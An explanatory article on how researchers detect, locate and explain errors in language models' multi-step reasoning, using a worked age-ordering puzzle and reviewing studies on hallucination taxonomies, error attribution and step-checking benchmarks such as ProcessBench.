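# Explaining why a language model's multi-step reasoning went wrong

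## What counts as an explanation of a wrong conclusion?

When a problem takes several steps, most current language models write out some reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning ends in a wrong conclusion. Explaining the error means tracing it to a line of the written reasoning, a statement in the question that the model misused, or a computation inside the model's neural network. Such errors still occur even though models have become much more capable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes both an OpenAI model's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026, and a critique by Apple researchers, who found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions.

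### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. For each new token the network takes in all the text so far, both the question and whatever it has already written, and computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

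p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the logits were 3 for "yes", 2 for "unknown" and 1 for "no", and every other token had negligible probability, the probabilities of these three would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

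A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called activations, that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the word "Dee" can use the activations at an earlier "Cal". Another part of the layer then transforms the values at each position separately. Training sets the network's parameters without anyone programming in a rule for "older than", so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network computes with them.

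A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a step is one unit of that reasoning, usually a sentence or a line of working. The model takes its own output as input, so a step can influence every token after it. Determining whether it did in a given case requires an experiment.

### Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee

Consider a prompt with three premises, meaning statements from which the model should reason. Ana is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cal. Dee is older than Cal. The question is whether Ana is older than Dee. Suppose the model writes this:

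1. Ana is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cal.
2. Dee is older than Cal, so Dee comes between Ben and Cal.
3. Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Dee, so Ana is older than Dee. The answer is yes.

The premises do not settle the question. *The Normative Status of Logic*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly defines a conclusion as following logically from premises if it is true in every case in which all of the premises are true. If Ana is 40, Ben is 30 and Cal is 20, Dee could be 25, which would make Ana older than Dee, or 50, which would make Ana younger. Both cases fit the prompt, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

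Leaving ties aside, three orderings fit the premises: Dee at the top, Dee between Ana and Ben, or Dee between Ben and Cal. Ana is older than Dee in two of them, so "yes" would be a reasonable guess if the orderings were equally likely. It is an error only because the question requires a deduction, and any judgment that a model has reasoned badly depends on a standard of this kind. Step 2 is less well supported than the answer it leads to, since it holds in only one of the orderings.

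### Missing facts, misread premises and faulty inferences

Every fact the model needed was in the prompt, so this question could not produce a missing-fact error, in which the model lacks or fails to recall a fact about the world. Suppose instead that the prompt gave Ana's birth year as 1991 and Dee's as the year the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit, which was 1990. Dee is older, but a model that recalls 1992 will conclude that Ana is, even though it compares the two dates correctly. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) use the same wrong launch date in *When the Chain Breaks* to illustrate ReasonDiag, their system for diagnosing chains of thought. ReasonDiag checks claims about the world by web search. To check whether a step follows from its premises, it translates both into formulas for Z3, an automated logic solver.

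If Step 2 had instead read "The problem states that Dee is younger than Ben," the ordering and the final answer would be the same, but the error would be a misread premise, because the model would have invented part of the problem. Ignoring or altering a condition also counts as misreading. In the version above, the model repeats "Dee is older than Cal" correctly but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, so the error is a faulty inference. A reader can't distinguish these kinds of error from the final answer alone.

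Researchers who read wrong solutions closely arrive at similar divisions. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted by hand the errors that Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct made on 583 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, using 21 classes. Misremembering a theorem is a missing-fact error. Ignoring a condition and adding one that the problem does not contain are both misread premises. In their class of incorrect logical implication, the current statement is true but the conclusion does not follow from it, which fits step 2 exactly. Other classes, such as copying the wrong value into the final answer, fit none of the three kinds well.

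Studies also classify the same error differently. Suppose a model applies a theorem whose conditions the problem does not meet. Yoshida and colleagues count this as a logical error. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), which sorts another 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, would put it under "conceptual" errors, a category for responses that lack or misuse a required fact or theorem. Either choice is reasonable, because the model may never have learned the theorem's conditions, or may have learned them and failed to check them, and the written solution will often look the same in both cases. Any count of how common each kind of error is depends on such decisions.

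### Is it a hallucination?

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, well-formed output that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Like *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it uses the common division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or break the response's own logic.

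Alansari and Luqman call the last of these logical inconsistency, which they describe as reasoning that contradicts itself. Their example is a model that answers 50 when asked for 5+5×5. The right answer is 30, and adding before multiplying gives 50. But a bare "50" contradicts nothing else in the response, so the example does not really fit the definition.

The same gap opens in a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, which gives logical inconsistency a category of its own beside factual and faithfulness hallucinations. In words, the category covers internal contradictions and errors in logical reasoning. The formula is narrower. With q for the query and r for the response, it amounts to this:

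H_L(q, r) ⇔ r ∉ F_logic(q), and r contains two statements ε_i and ε_j such that ε_i ⊕ ε_j

F_logic(q) is the set of logically sound responses to the query, and ⊕ means that two statements contradict each other. The answer about Ana and Dee meets the first condition but not the second. If Ana is 40, Ben 30, Dee 25 and Cal 20, all the model's claims about the four ages are true, so no two of them can contradict each other.

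Broader definitions cover the case. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, lists both logical errors and contradictions under "internal inconsistency". *ReasoningLens* (2026), a tool for inspecting long chains of thought, counts non-sequiturs as logical errors. For logic problems, it is more useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a confident conclusion or an invented detail of the problem that the given premises do not support. A detector that checked only for contradictions would not flag step 2.

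### Detecting, localising, explaining and repairing

Researchers use "diagnosis" and "root cause" for several different tasks, and success at one of them does not guarantee success at another.

| Task | Question | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything wrong? | Yes. The premises leave the matter open, and the model gave a definite answer. |
| Localisation | Where did it go wrong? | At step 2, which places Dee below Ben. |
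| Causal explanation | What made the model write that? | The text does not reveal it. One candidate is a tendency to force everyone into a single ranking. |
| Repair | What should stand there instead? | "Dee is older than Cal, but she may be older or younger than Ana and Ben." The answer becomes "cannot tell". |

Locating the error is harder than the table suggests. The false certainty becomes visible in step 3, but step 3 follows from step 2. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) checks the logic of each step against only the premises it depends on, and uses the label "accumulation error" for steps that are wrong because of errors they inherit. The localisation prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instructs a model to find the step that derailed the reasoning and ignore the later step where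 the failure surfaces. It counts a step as erroneous if the problem statement and earlier verified steps cannot justify it. The prompt in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to list every uncorrected error, mark those that stem from an earlier error, and write a local repair for each. Two methods can therefore report different numbers of errors in the same solution even when they agree about what went wrong in it.

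*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can often correct an error that it cannot classify. The researchers used GPT-4 to insert a single error into each of 1,800 solutions to mathematics problems. They then gave models four tasks: say whether a solution contained an error, find the first wrong step, choose the error's type from a list of nine, and correct the error. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4 itself detected 93% of the errors, located 84% and corrected 88%, but named the right type for only 52%.

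None of the four tasks requires finding the cause of an error, although the paper calls the first wrong step the "root cause". These errors occurred because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to plant them, but choosing an error type from the list would not reveal that.

Finding a mistake is also a different skill from fixing it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that models of that time generally struggled to find logical mistakes but performed better once the researchers gave them the location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error even when given a correct reference solution.

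A repair can also succeed without a causal explanation. Yoshida and colleagues turned their most frequent error classes into a short checklist in the prompt, with questions such as whether the model had assumed anything the problem did not state. Scores rose across three families of models. This is good evidence that the classes describe real and widespread faults, but it shows little about what causes them inside the models.

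### The broken rule and the cause

"Why did the model get this wrong?" can be a normative question or a causal one. The normative question is which rule of good reasoning the model broke. In step 2, the error is that "Dee is older than Cal" and "Ben is older than Cal" together don't imply anything about which of Dee and Ben is older. The causal question is what made the model break the rule. Kant drew this distinction for human thought, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. He held that logic teaches how the understanding "ought to proceed" and leaves aside how it in fact thinks.

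The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts, and both from reasons that merely explain the action. One of its examples is a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. Lower child obesity favours the tax, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Studying the merits of the tax would not reveal that motive. A chain of thought raises a similar worry because it reads like a justification. Its logical soundness is separate from its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what actually produced the answer.

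Work on language models often conflates the two questions. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, has a model choose the type of error in a faulty chain of reasoning from a fixed list, and describes this as identifying the error's "underlying cause". But a type such as "logical error" only identifies which rule was broken, not why a particular model broke it on a particular prompt.

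Step 2 could have several causes. The premise about Dee came last, and the model may have placed her directly above the name it had just read. Or most ordering puzzles in its training data may have had one complete ranking as their solution, so that it produces a complete ranking whether or not the premises determine one. Or the network may have represented that Dee's place was open, but this information had too little effect on the logits. The normative explanation is the same in all three cases, but the predictions differ. Moving the premise about Dee to the front should change the outcome if its position is the cause, and should matter much less if the cause is the training data.

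A given cause also doesn't always break a rule. If the prompt had added that Ben is older than Dee, the same habit of placing Dee just above Cal would have produced a correct ranking.

### Steps, premises and components

Researchers look for the causes of a wrong conclusion in the written steps, the premises, and the network's internal components. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on the sentences that most influence a model's final answer, the attention heads that give those sentences more weight, and the directions in the activations that correspond to behaviours such as backtracking. Work on premises covers the statements in the question and any passages that a search system has retrieved for the model.

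Attribution means assigning shares of responsibility for an output to any of these parts, and a few techniques and terms recur in it:

- Ablation removes or replaces a part, such as a step, a passage or an attention head, to see what changes.
- Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another to test whether they cause an output.
- A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behaviour.
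- An attribution graph is a map, for one prompt, of how parts of the input and the network influenced the output.

To apply activation patching to the example, researchers could write a second prompt in which Dee is older than Ana, so that the model correctly answers "no". They would then copy one layer's activations at the word "Dee" from that run into the original run. If the answer changed from "yes" to "no", those activations would carry information about Dee's place that the model uses.

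A finding in one of the three places may not explain the other two. For example, if deleting step 2 changed the answer from "yes" to "cannot tell", then step 2 helped cause the "yes", but we still wouldn't know why the model wrote step 2.

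## How often is the fault a bad inference rather than a missing fact?

Two counts from 2026 found that language models' errors on reasoning tasks seldom come from facts the models never learned. The counts differ on which errors are most common. In one, nearly all errors on a mathematics benchmark were classed as reasoning errors, while in the other, most hallucinations were false statements of facts the model knows.

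### HalluGuard's 88.9% and 98.1%

The higher figures come from *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a method for detecting hallucinations. It distinguishes data-driven hallucinations, which stem from flawed, biased or incomplete knowledge acquired in training, from reasoning-driven ones, which stem from failures while the model produces its answer, such as logical inconsistencies or breakdowns in multi-step reasoning. On Natural, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, *HalluGuard* attributes 88.9% of 3,499 errors to logical missteps and 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it attributes 98.1% of 1,985 wrong answers to reasoning and 1.9% to factual flaws.

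These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The paper doesn't name the models that made the errors or explain how anyone sorted them. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so the 1,985 wrong answers must come from repeated attempts, several models, or both. The counts for the two error types are also inconsistent with that total, since 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual flaws add up to 1,965, not 1,985. If 19 is a misprint for 39, the total is correct and the percentages are very nearly correct.

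The mathematics in the paper rests on a different definition. It represents the correct answer as a vector u*, the model's actual answer as u_h, and the average of the answers the model would give over many random draws as E[u_h]. The triangle inequality then gives:

‖u* − u_h‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u_h]‖ + ‖u_h − E[u_h]‖

The data-driven term is the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer, and the reasoning-driven term is the distance from that average to the answer the model actually gave. The reasoning-driven term therefore roughly measures how much the answer varies from one attempt to the next. But a model can reason badly in the same way every time. If it placed Dee between Ben and Cal on every attempt, the variation would be close to zero and the formula would class a faulty inference as data-driven. A model that did not know when the Hubble telescope was launched, and guessed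 a new year each time, would get a high reasoning-driven term.

HalluGuard itself is a score that estimates both terms without knowing the correct answer:

det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

K is a matrix that the method computes from the model's internal representations of several sampled answers. Its determinant stands in for the data-driven term. The other two parts of the score, σ_max and κ, stand in for the reasoning-driven term. σ_max limits how much a small disturbance can grow at each token, and κ measures how unstable K is. Zeng and colleagues report that on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the data-driven part has a correlation of 0.84 and the reasoning-driven part 0.39. On MATH-500, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.88. This suggests that the two parts respond to different kinds of task. The comparison is between whole benchmarks, so it doesn't check whether any individual error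 has the right label. When the researchers used the score to choose among partial solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 72.7% to 81%.

One of the paper's cases shows how a misread premise can be counted as a reasoning error. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he has $72 left. The model changes "four weeks" to "40 days", multiplies 3 by 40 to get 120, and answers $108. HalluGuard's data-driven signal rises slightly at the misreading, but the reasoning-driven signal dominates by the final answer. Yet the misreading is the only mistake, since $108 would be correct if John had saved for 40 days.

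### Facts that a model knows but gets wrong

The other count appears in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a context-sensitive factual hallucination as a factual error that a model makes during its reasoning even though it has the relevant knowledge. For example, a model might write midway through a long solution that Hubble went into orbit in 1992, but answer "1990" when asked directly.

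To measure how common this is, the researchers sampled 2,500 examples from BOBA, a dataset that they also use for mathematical training. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the second of which is a reasoning model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, acted as the judge:

1. The judge decided whether each final answer was correct.
2. For each wrong answer, it located the hallucinated step and labelled it either a conflict with the context or a factual hallucination.
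3. If the label was factual, it rewrote the fact as a standalone question.
4. The researchers put that question to the original model. If the model got it wrong again, the error counted as a knowledge gap. If the model got it right, the error counted as context-sensitive.

Among the samples in which the models hallucinated, nearly 70% fell into the context-sensitive group. Knowledge gaps accounted for a small fraction, especially for the Thinking model.

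The procedure has no category for an inference that doesn't follow. The judge would have to label step 2 of the example about Ana and Dee as either a context conflict or a factual hallucination. If it chose factual hallucination and rewrote the step as "Given these three premises, where does Dee come?", the model might well answer correctly, and the faulty inference would be counted in the 70%.

A correct answer to the standalone question also doesn't prove that the context caused the original error. Suppose a model recalls a fact correctly 60% of the time, whatever the context. If the researchers ask the standalone question once after each error, the model will get it right in about 60% of those cases by chance, and each will count as context-sensitive. Asking each question many times, both with and without the preceding reasoning, would distinguish an effect of context from chance.

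### Can the two figures be reconciled?

The table applies each scheme to four errors. The "four weeks" entry for HalluGuard is the paper's own example. The other labels follow from the schemes' definitions.

| Error | Zeng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned when Hubble was launched | Data-driven | Knowledge gap |
| The model knows the date but writes the wrong one | Reasoning-driven by source, factual by content | Context-sensitive factual |
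| "Four weeks" becomes "40 days" | Mainly reasoning-driven by the final answer | Probably context conflict |
| "Dee is older than Cal, so Dee comes between Ben and Cal" | Reasoning-driven | No category |

The second row matters most. If *HalluGuard* sorted errors by their source, misstating a fact the model had learned would count as a reasoning failure, and the two studies would be compatible. If it sorted them by content, the same error would count as a factual inaccuracy. The studies would then conflict sharply on mathematical problems, with 1.9% of errors factual in one and about 70% or more in the other. *HalluGuard* does not describe the sorting, so readers can't tell from the published figures which method it used.

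The two percentages can't be combined, and neither is an estimate of how often models draw faulty inferences. HalluGuard's total probably includes misread premises. Most of the 70% should arguably count as missing-fact errors, because that term covers facts a model fails to recall as well as facts it never learned. The two studies do support the narrower conclusion that teaching these models more facts would prevent only a small share of their errors on such tasks.

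### When a familiar association beats the inference

Researchers can avoid having to sort errors afterwards by building questions on which a particular kind of mistake is likely. McKenna and colleagues did something like this with LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). In these tasks, a model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Suppose the premise is that Paris hosted a conference and the hypothesis is that Paris is the capital of France. The hypothesis is true, but it doesn't follow from the premise.

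McKenna and colleagues identified two biases. Under the attestation bias, a model tends to accept a hypothesis that appears in its training data, regardless of the premise. Under the relative-frequency bias, it accepts a hypothesis more readily when the hypothesis's wording is more common in training text than the premise's. In both cases, the model's knowledge of language and the world interferes with the inference. The three models tested are now very old, so the study is useful mainly for the two mechanisms it proposed.

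Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call it "inference misalignment", a mismatch between the answer that the prompt supports and the answer that familiar associations favour. In one of their examples, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the person needs to bring the car.

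In their mathematical model, a prompt contains "keys", such as "50 metres" and "car wash", and each key calls up a "task", such as choosing transport by distance or checking what the job requires. Write z for the prompt, y_s for the shortcut answer and y* for the correct one. The paper derives this approximate relation:

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

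Here π(k, t) is how often a key and task occur together in the training data. The subscript s marks the shortcut pair, and the star marks the correct pair. The last ratio compares how strongly each pair leads to its answer. If the distance pair were nine times as common as the car-wash pair, and each led equally strongly to its answer, the model would output "walk" about 90% of the time.

The derivation assumes that, once the prompt has called up both pairs, nothing else in it changes the balance between them. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because good reasoning would consist of using the rest of the prompt to change that balance. An extension relaxes the assumption by letting the prompt raise or lower the weight of each pair by up to a factor of B. The shortcut pair still carries more weight if it is more than B² times as common as the other pair, which is more than nine times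 when B = 3. The researchers couldn't measure whether real associations are this lopsided because the training data of the models they tested is not public.

### The two parts of TrapQA

The researchers' test, TrapQA, has one part about scientists and one about everyday decisions. The scientist part, Scientist QA, contains 2,925 questions. Each question describes a person in terms that fit two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out.

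One question asks whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein received the prize and Witten did not. In separate conversations, the researchers also ask the model whether each man received the prize. A model that answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein had the facts it needed and failed to use them.

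The fault was often a bad inference. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both probes correctly for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These failures made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight combinations of model and thinking setting, the share of errors with both probes correct ranged from 36% to 80%. The model got both probes wrong in at most 5.5% of errors, and exactly one right in the remaining errors.

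Supplying the profiles of both scientists almost eliminated the errors. The highest error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations produced no errors. The models could therefore compare the scientists when given the facts. They had trouble recalling the right fact while answering a different question, which is close to the context-sensitive error that the Qwen study describes, but in much larger models. This result is weaker evidence of faulty inference from correctly stated premises.

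The frequency explanation also fits poorly with the results on fame. Every combination made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, but if common associations mislead models, one might expect more errors. The researchers conclude that the shortcut involves particular associations, such as one between a person and an award, rather than fame in general. That may be right, but fame was the only proxy for frequency that they measured. Models may also know more about famous people, which would make those people easier to rule out.

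Real-Life Constrained QA puts the decisive information in the prompt, so it comes closer to testing inference. It has 500 questions with two options each. In one, somebody is reporting a toll error to payroll. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. What should the person submit to payroll? The intended reasoning goes like this:

1. Payroll only needs something it can scan, so a copy will do.
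2. The toll agency needs the original.
3. The person should therefore give payroll the copy and keep the original.

A model chose the original, perhaps because expense claims and original receipts often appear together. The intended answer is sensible, but it assumes that payroll doesn't return the original after scanning it. Some of the recorded errors may reflect similar assumptions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode 36.4%. These are error rates on questions that the researchers designed as traps, so they can't be compared with the 70% or the 98.1%, which are shares of errors. The researchers ran no separate probes for this part either. A model that told someone to walk to a brake inspection without the trailer might have ignored the purpose of the visit, or might not have known that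 the switch to be tested is on the trailer.

### Misread premises that look like bad logic

A model may have all the information it needs in the prompt, misread the problem, and then reason correctly from that misreading to a wrong conclusion. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) studied this in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*. They gave reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, graph-colouring problems, in which a model must colour a set of points so that no two points connected by an edge share a colour. They varied the complexity of the problems and the story used to present them, compared error rates, and examined the models' written reasoning and explanations.

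The models often treated two points as connected when the prompt contained no edge between them. These invented edges appeared to account for a significant fraction of every model's wrong answers, and for the vast majority of some models' wrong answers.

A misread premise can look like bad logic. Suppose a model is asked whether two colours are enough for three points, A, B and C, with edges from A to B and from B to C, when points joined by an edge must have different colours. They are, since A and C can both be red and B blue. If the model mistakenly adds an edge from A to C, it will conclude that two colours are too few, which is correct for the graph with the extra edge. Someone who saw only the conclusion would probably call it a failure of deduction, but comparing every edge in the model's reasoning with the list in the prompt would reveal the misread premise. Counts made without this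 comparison, or without a category for its result, will tend to overstate how often models reason invalidly.

### Does reasoning training raise or lower hallucination?

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yao and colleagues showing that reasoning models can be more prone to hallucination in certain settings, particularly because of poorly calibrated uncertainty and post-training. But in their own comparison, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was much more accurate than the Instruct version and had very few knowledge gaps, although many context-sensitive errors remained.

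The researchers also report scores for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. This common method for training reasoning rewards each answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same question. The score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4 to 73.4. Scores on the three benchmarks the paper uses to measure hallucination rose much less, from 48.0 to 51.1 on HaluEval, from 18.5 to 19.6 on TruthfulQA and from 9.1 to 9.7 on HotpotQA. The training did no visible harm, but most of the gain in mathematics did not carry over. The training data also included 2,000 HotpotQA questions, so these results don't isolate the effect of mathematical training.

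TrapQA shows what happens when a model does more reasoning before it answers, which is a separate matter from how its developers trained it. These are the error rates on Scientist QA when Hu and colleagues gave the models only the two names:

| Model | Low thinking or non-reasoning mode | High thinking or reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
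| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.2% |

More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal and GPT slightly, while Gemini did a little worse. Gemini's low rates warrant some caution because the researchers used a Gemini model to write the questions.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people count. A longer chain of thought has more places to go wrong. If each step independently had a 1% chance of containing a hallucination, a 10-step solution would contain at least one about 10% of the time and a 100-step solution about 63% of the time. But a model can also use the extra steps to catch its mistakes. Reasoning training could therefore increase the number of hallucinated steps while reducing the number of wrong answers, and a study that counted only one of these would miss the change in the other.

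## Can the faulty step be found by checking the written reasoning?

The most direct way to find a faulty step is to check the chain of thought line by line, without rerunning the model or examining its internals. Strong language models can now do this fairly well on short mathematics and logic problems, but published results are much worse for long records of several AI agents working together.

### The first error

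In most tests of localisation, a checker has to find the earliest step that contains an error. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the checker is given a problem and a solution with steps s_0, …, s_{n−1}, and outputs the index of the earliest incorrect step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the solution about Ana and Dee, the right output is 1, because the earliest error is in step 2 and the indices start from zero.

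The task excludes later steps because it is often unclear how to judge them. Step 3 of that solution follows from step 2 but is not supported by the premises, so two careful people could label it differently even if they agree about step 2.

The solution may be lost at a different step from the first error. After step 2, the model could still have noticed that nothing makes Dee younger than Ben, and answered correctly. Failure became inevitable only when it committed to "yes" in step 3. The problem can also start before the first error. Suppose the model had begun with "I'll put all four people in a single ranking." This plan contains no false statement, but a model that sticks to it can't reach the right answer. A test of first-error localisation gives credit only for identifying step 2. To measure how likely failure had become at each point, researchers would have to resample the rest of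 the solution from there.

### Scorers, judges and solvers

A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a solution. To locate an error, researchers choose a threshold and select the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 0.5.

How well a process reward model finds faulty steps depends heavily on its training labels. Some labels come from people, as in PRM800K, a large dataset of human judgments on individual steps. The labels for Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, came from a cheaper method, which estimates how often a model that continues from a given step reaches the correct final answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that such labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, and that a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. If the question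 had been whether Ana is older than Cal, a solution containing step 2 would still have ended with the correct "yes", so step 2 would have received a favourable label.

Researchers can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge that reads the problem and solution, reasons about them, and gives the position of the first error. Tyen and colleagues compared three prompts: one that covered the whole solution, one that asked for a yes or no on each step, and one that also had the model reason about each step before deciding. Accuracy on error-free solutions fell considerably from the simplest prompt to the most elaborate. They hypothesize that each additional call to the model adds another chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps would pass only about 60% of error-free ten-step solutions.

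The risk of rejecting sound reasoning is sometimes worth taking. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads each mathematical proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if every reading finds it correct. If each reading independently had a 30% chance of catching a subtle flaw, eight readings would catch it 94% of the time, but a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof would grow to about 15%. The system scored 82.1 on Rough F1, well above GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting. Because the system accepts or rejects whole proofs, this score measures how well it detects flawed proofs, not how well it locates the faulty step.

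The third approach, which ReasonDiag uses for inferences, is to translate steps into formal logic for a solver to check. To test step 2, write the premises as A > B, B > C and D > C, then add the denial of the step's conclusion:

¬(B > D ∧ D > C)

If some assignment of ages satisfies all four formulas, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Here a solver could return the earlier counterexample, with A = 40, B = 30, C = 20 and D = 50. The check is exact, but only for the formulas it receives. If the translation wrongly included B > D as a premise, step 2 would pass. Many steps in ordinary prose, such as a judgment that one explanation is more plausible than another, have no obvious translation. Researchers also use formal tools to train process reward models, and *VeriBound* (2026) studies how well models trained this way generalise.

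### How people label the errors

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each one, with access to a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined them until three gave the same answer. About 30% of candidate solutions were discarded, mostly because no three experts agreed.

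Experts often disagreed even about the solutions that remained. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, the first three experts agreed on 47.8% of the faulty solutions and 80.1% of the sound ones. The benchmark therefore leaves out many solutions whose first error is disputed, so scores on it probably overstate how well a checker would do on all solutions.

The experts also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on the grade-school set GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems, at least for the models of 2024.

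Tyen and colleagues chose simpler material for their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake. It has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, annotators without special expertise read each solution up to its first mistake. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 on every task, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A program produced most of the labels for the fifth task, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

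Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, separate missing facts from faulty inferences more clearly. In REVEAL, their dataset of general-knowledge questions, annotators mark whether each step states a fact, draws an inference, or does both. They check the facts against Wikipedia, and in a separate task they judge the inferences assuming that all stated facts are true. For example, if a model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population, the figure for Texas is wrong but the inference is correct.

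The annotators agreed much less often than those who labelled BIG-Bench Mistake. Alpha was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, and the researchers left 18% of the answers out of the main benchmark because they were too contentious. Some of the questions ask for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, so it is often debatable which assumptions are acceptable in a step. The checkers that Jacovi and colleagues tested, including GPT-3 and PaLM 2, had particular trouble judging whether an inference was correct.

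### How well do checkers score?

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of solutions with its best prompt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report much higher scores for newer reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of solutions on which each model gave exactly the right location.

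| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, so comparing them suggests that training a model to reason at length helps it find errors in some tasks, but hardly at all in arithmetic. The GPT-4 column overstates the progress because its figures match GPT-4's scores with the whole-solution prompt. With other prompts, GPT-4 had already reached 67.7% on logical deduction and 90.7% on shuffled objects. Even so, the old conclusion that language models cannot find reasoning errors no longer holds for tasks like these. OpenAI's o3 dates from 2025, and current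 models may well do better.

ProcessBench scores combine two accuracies. If a is the share of faulty solutions for which the checker finds the first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

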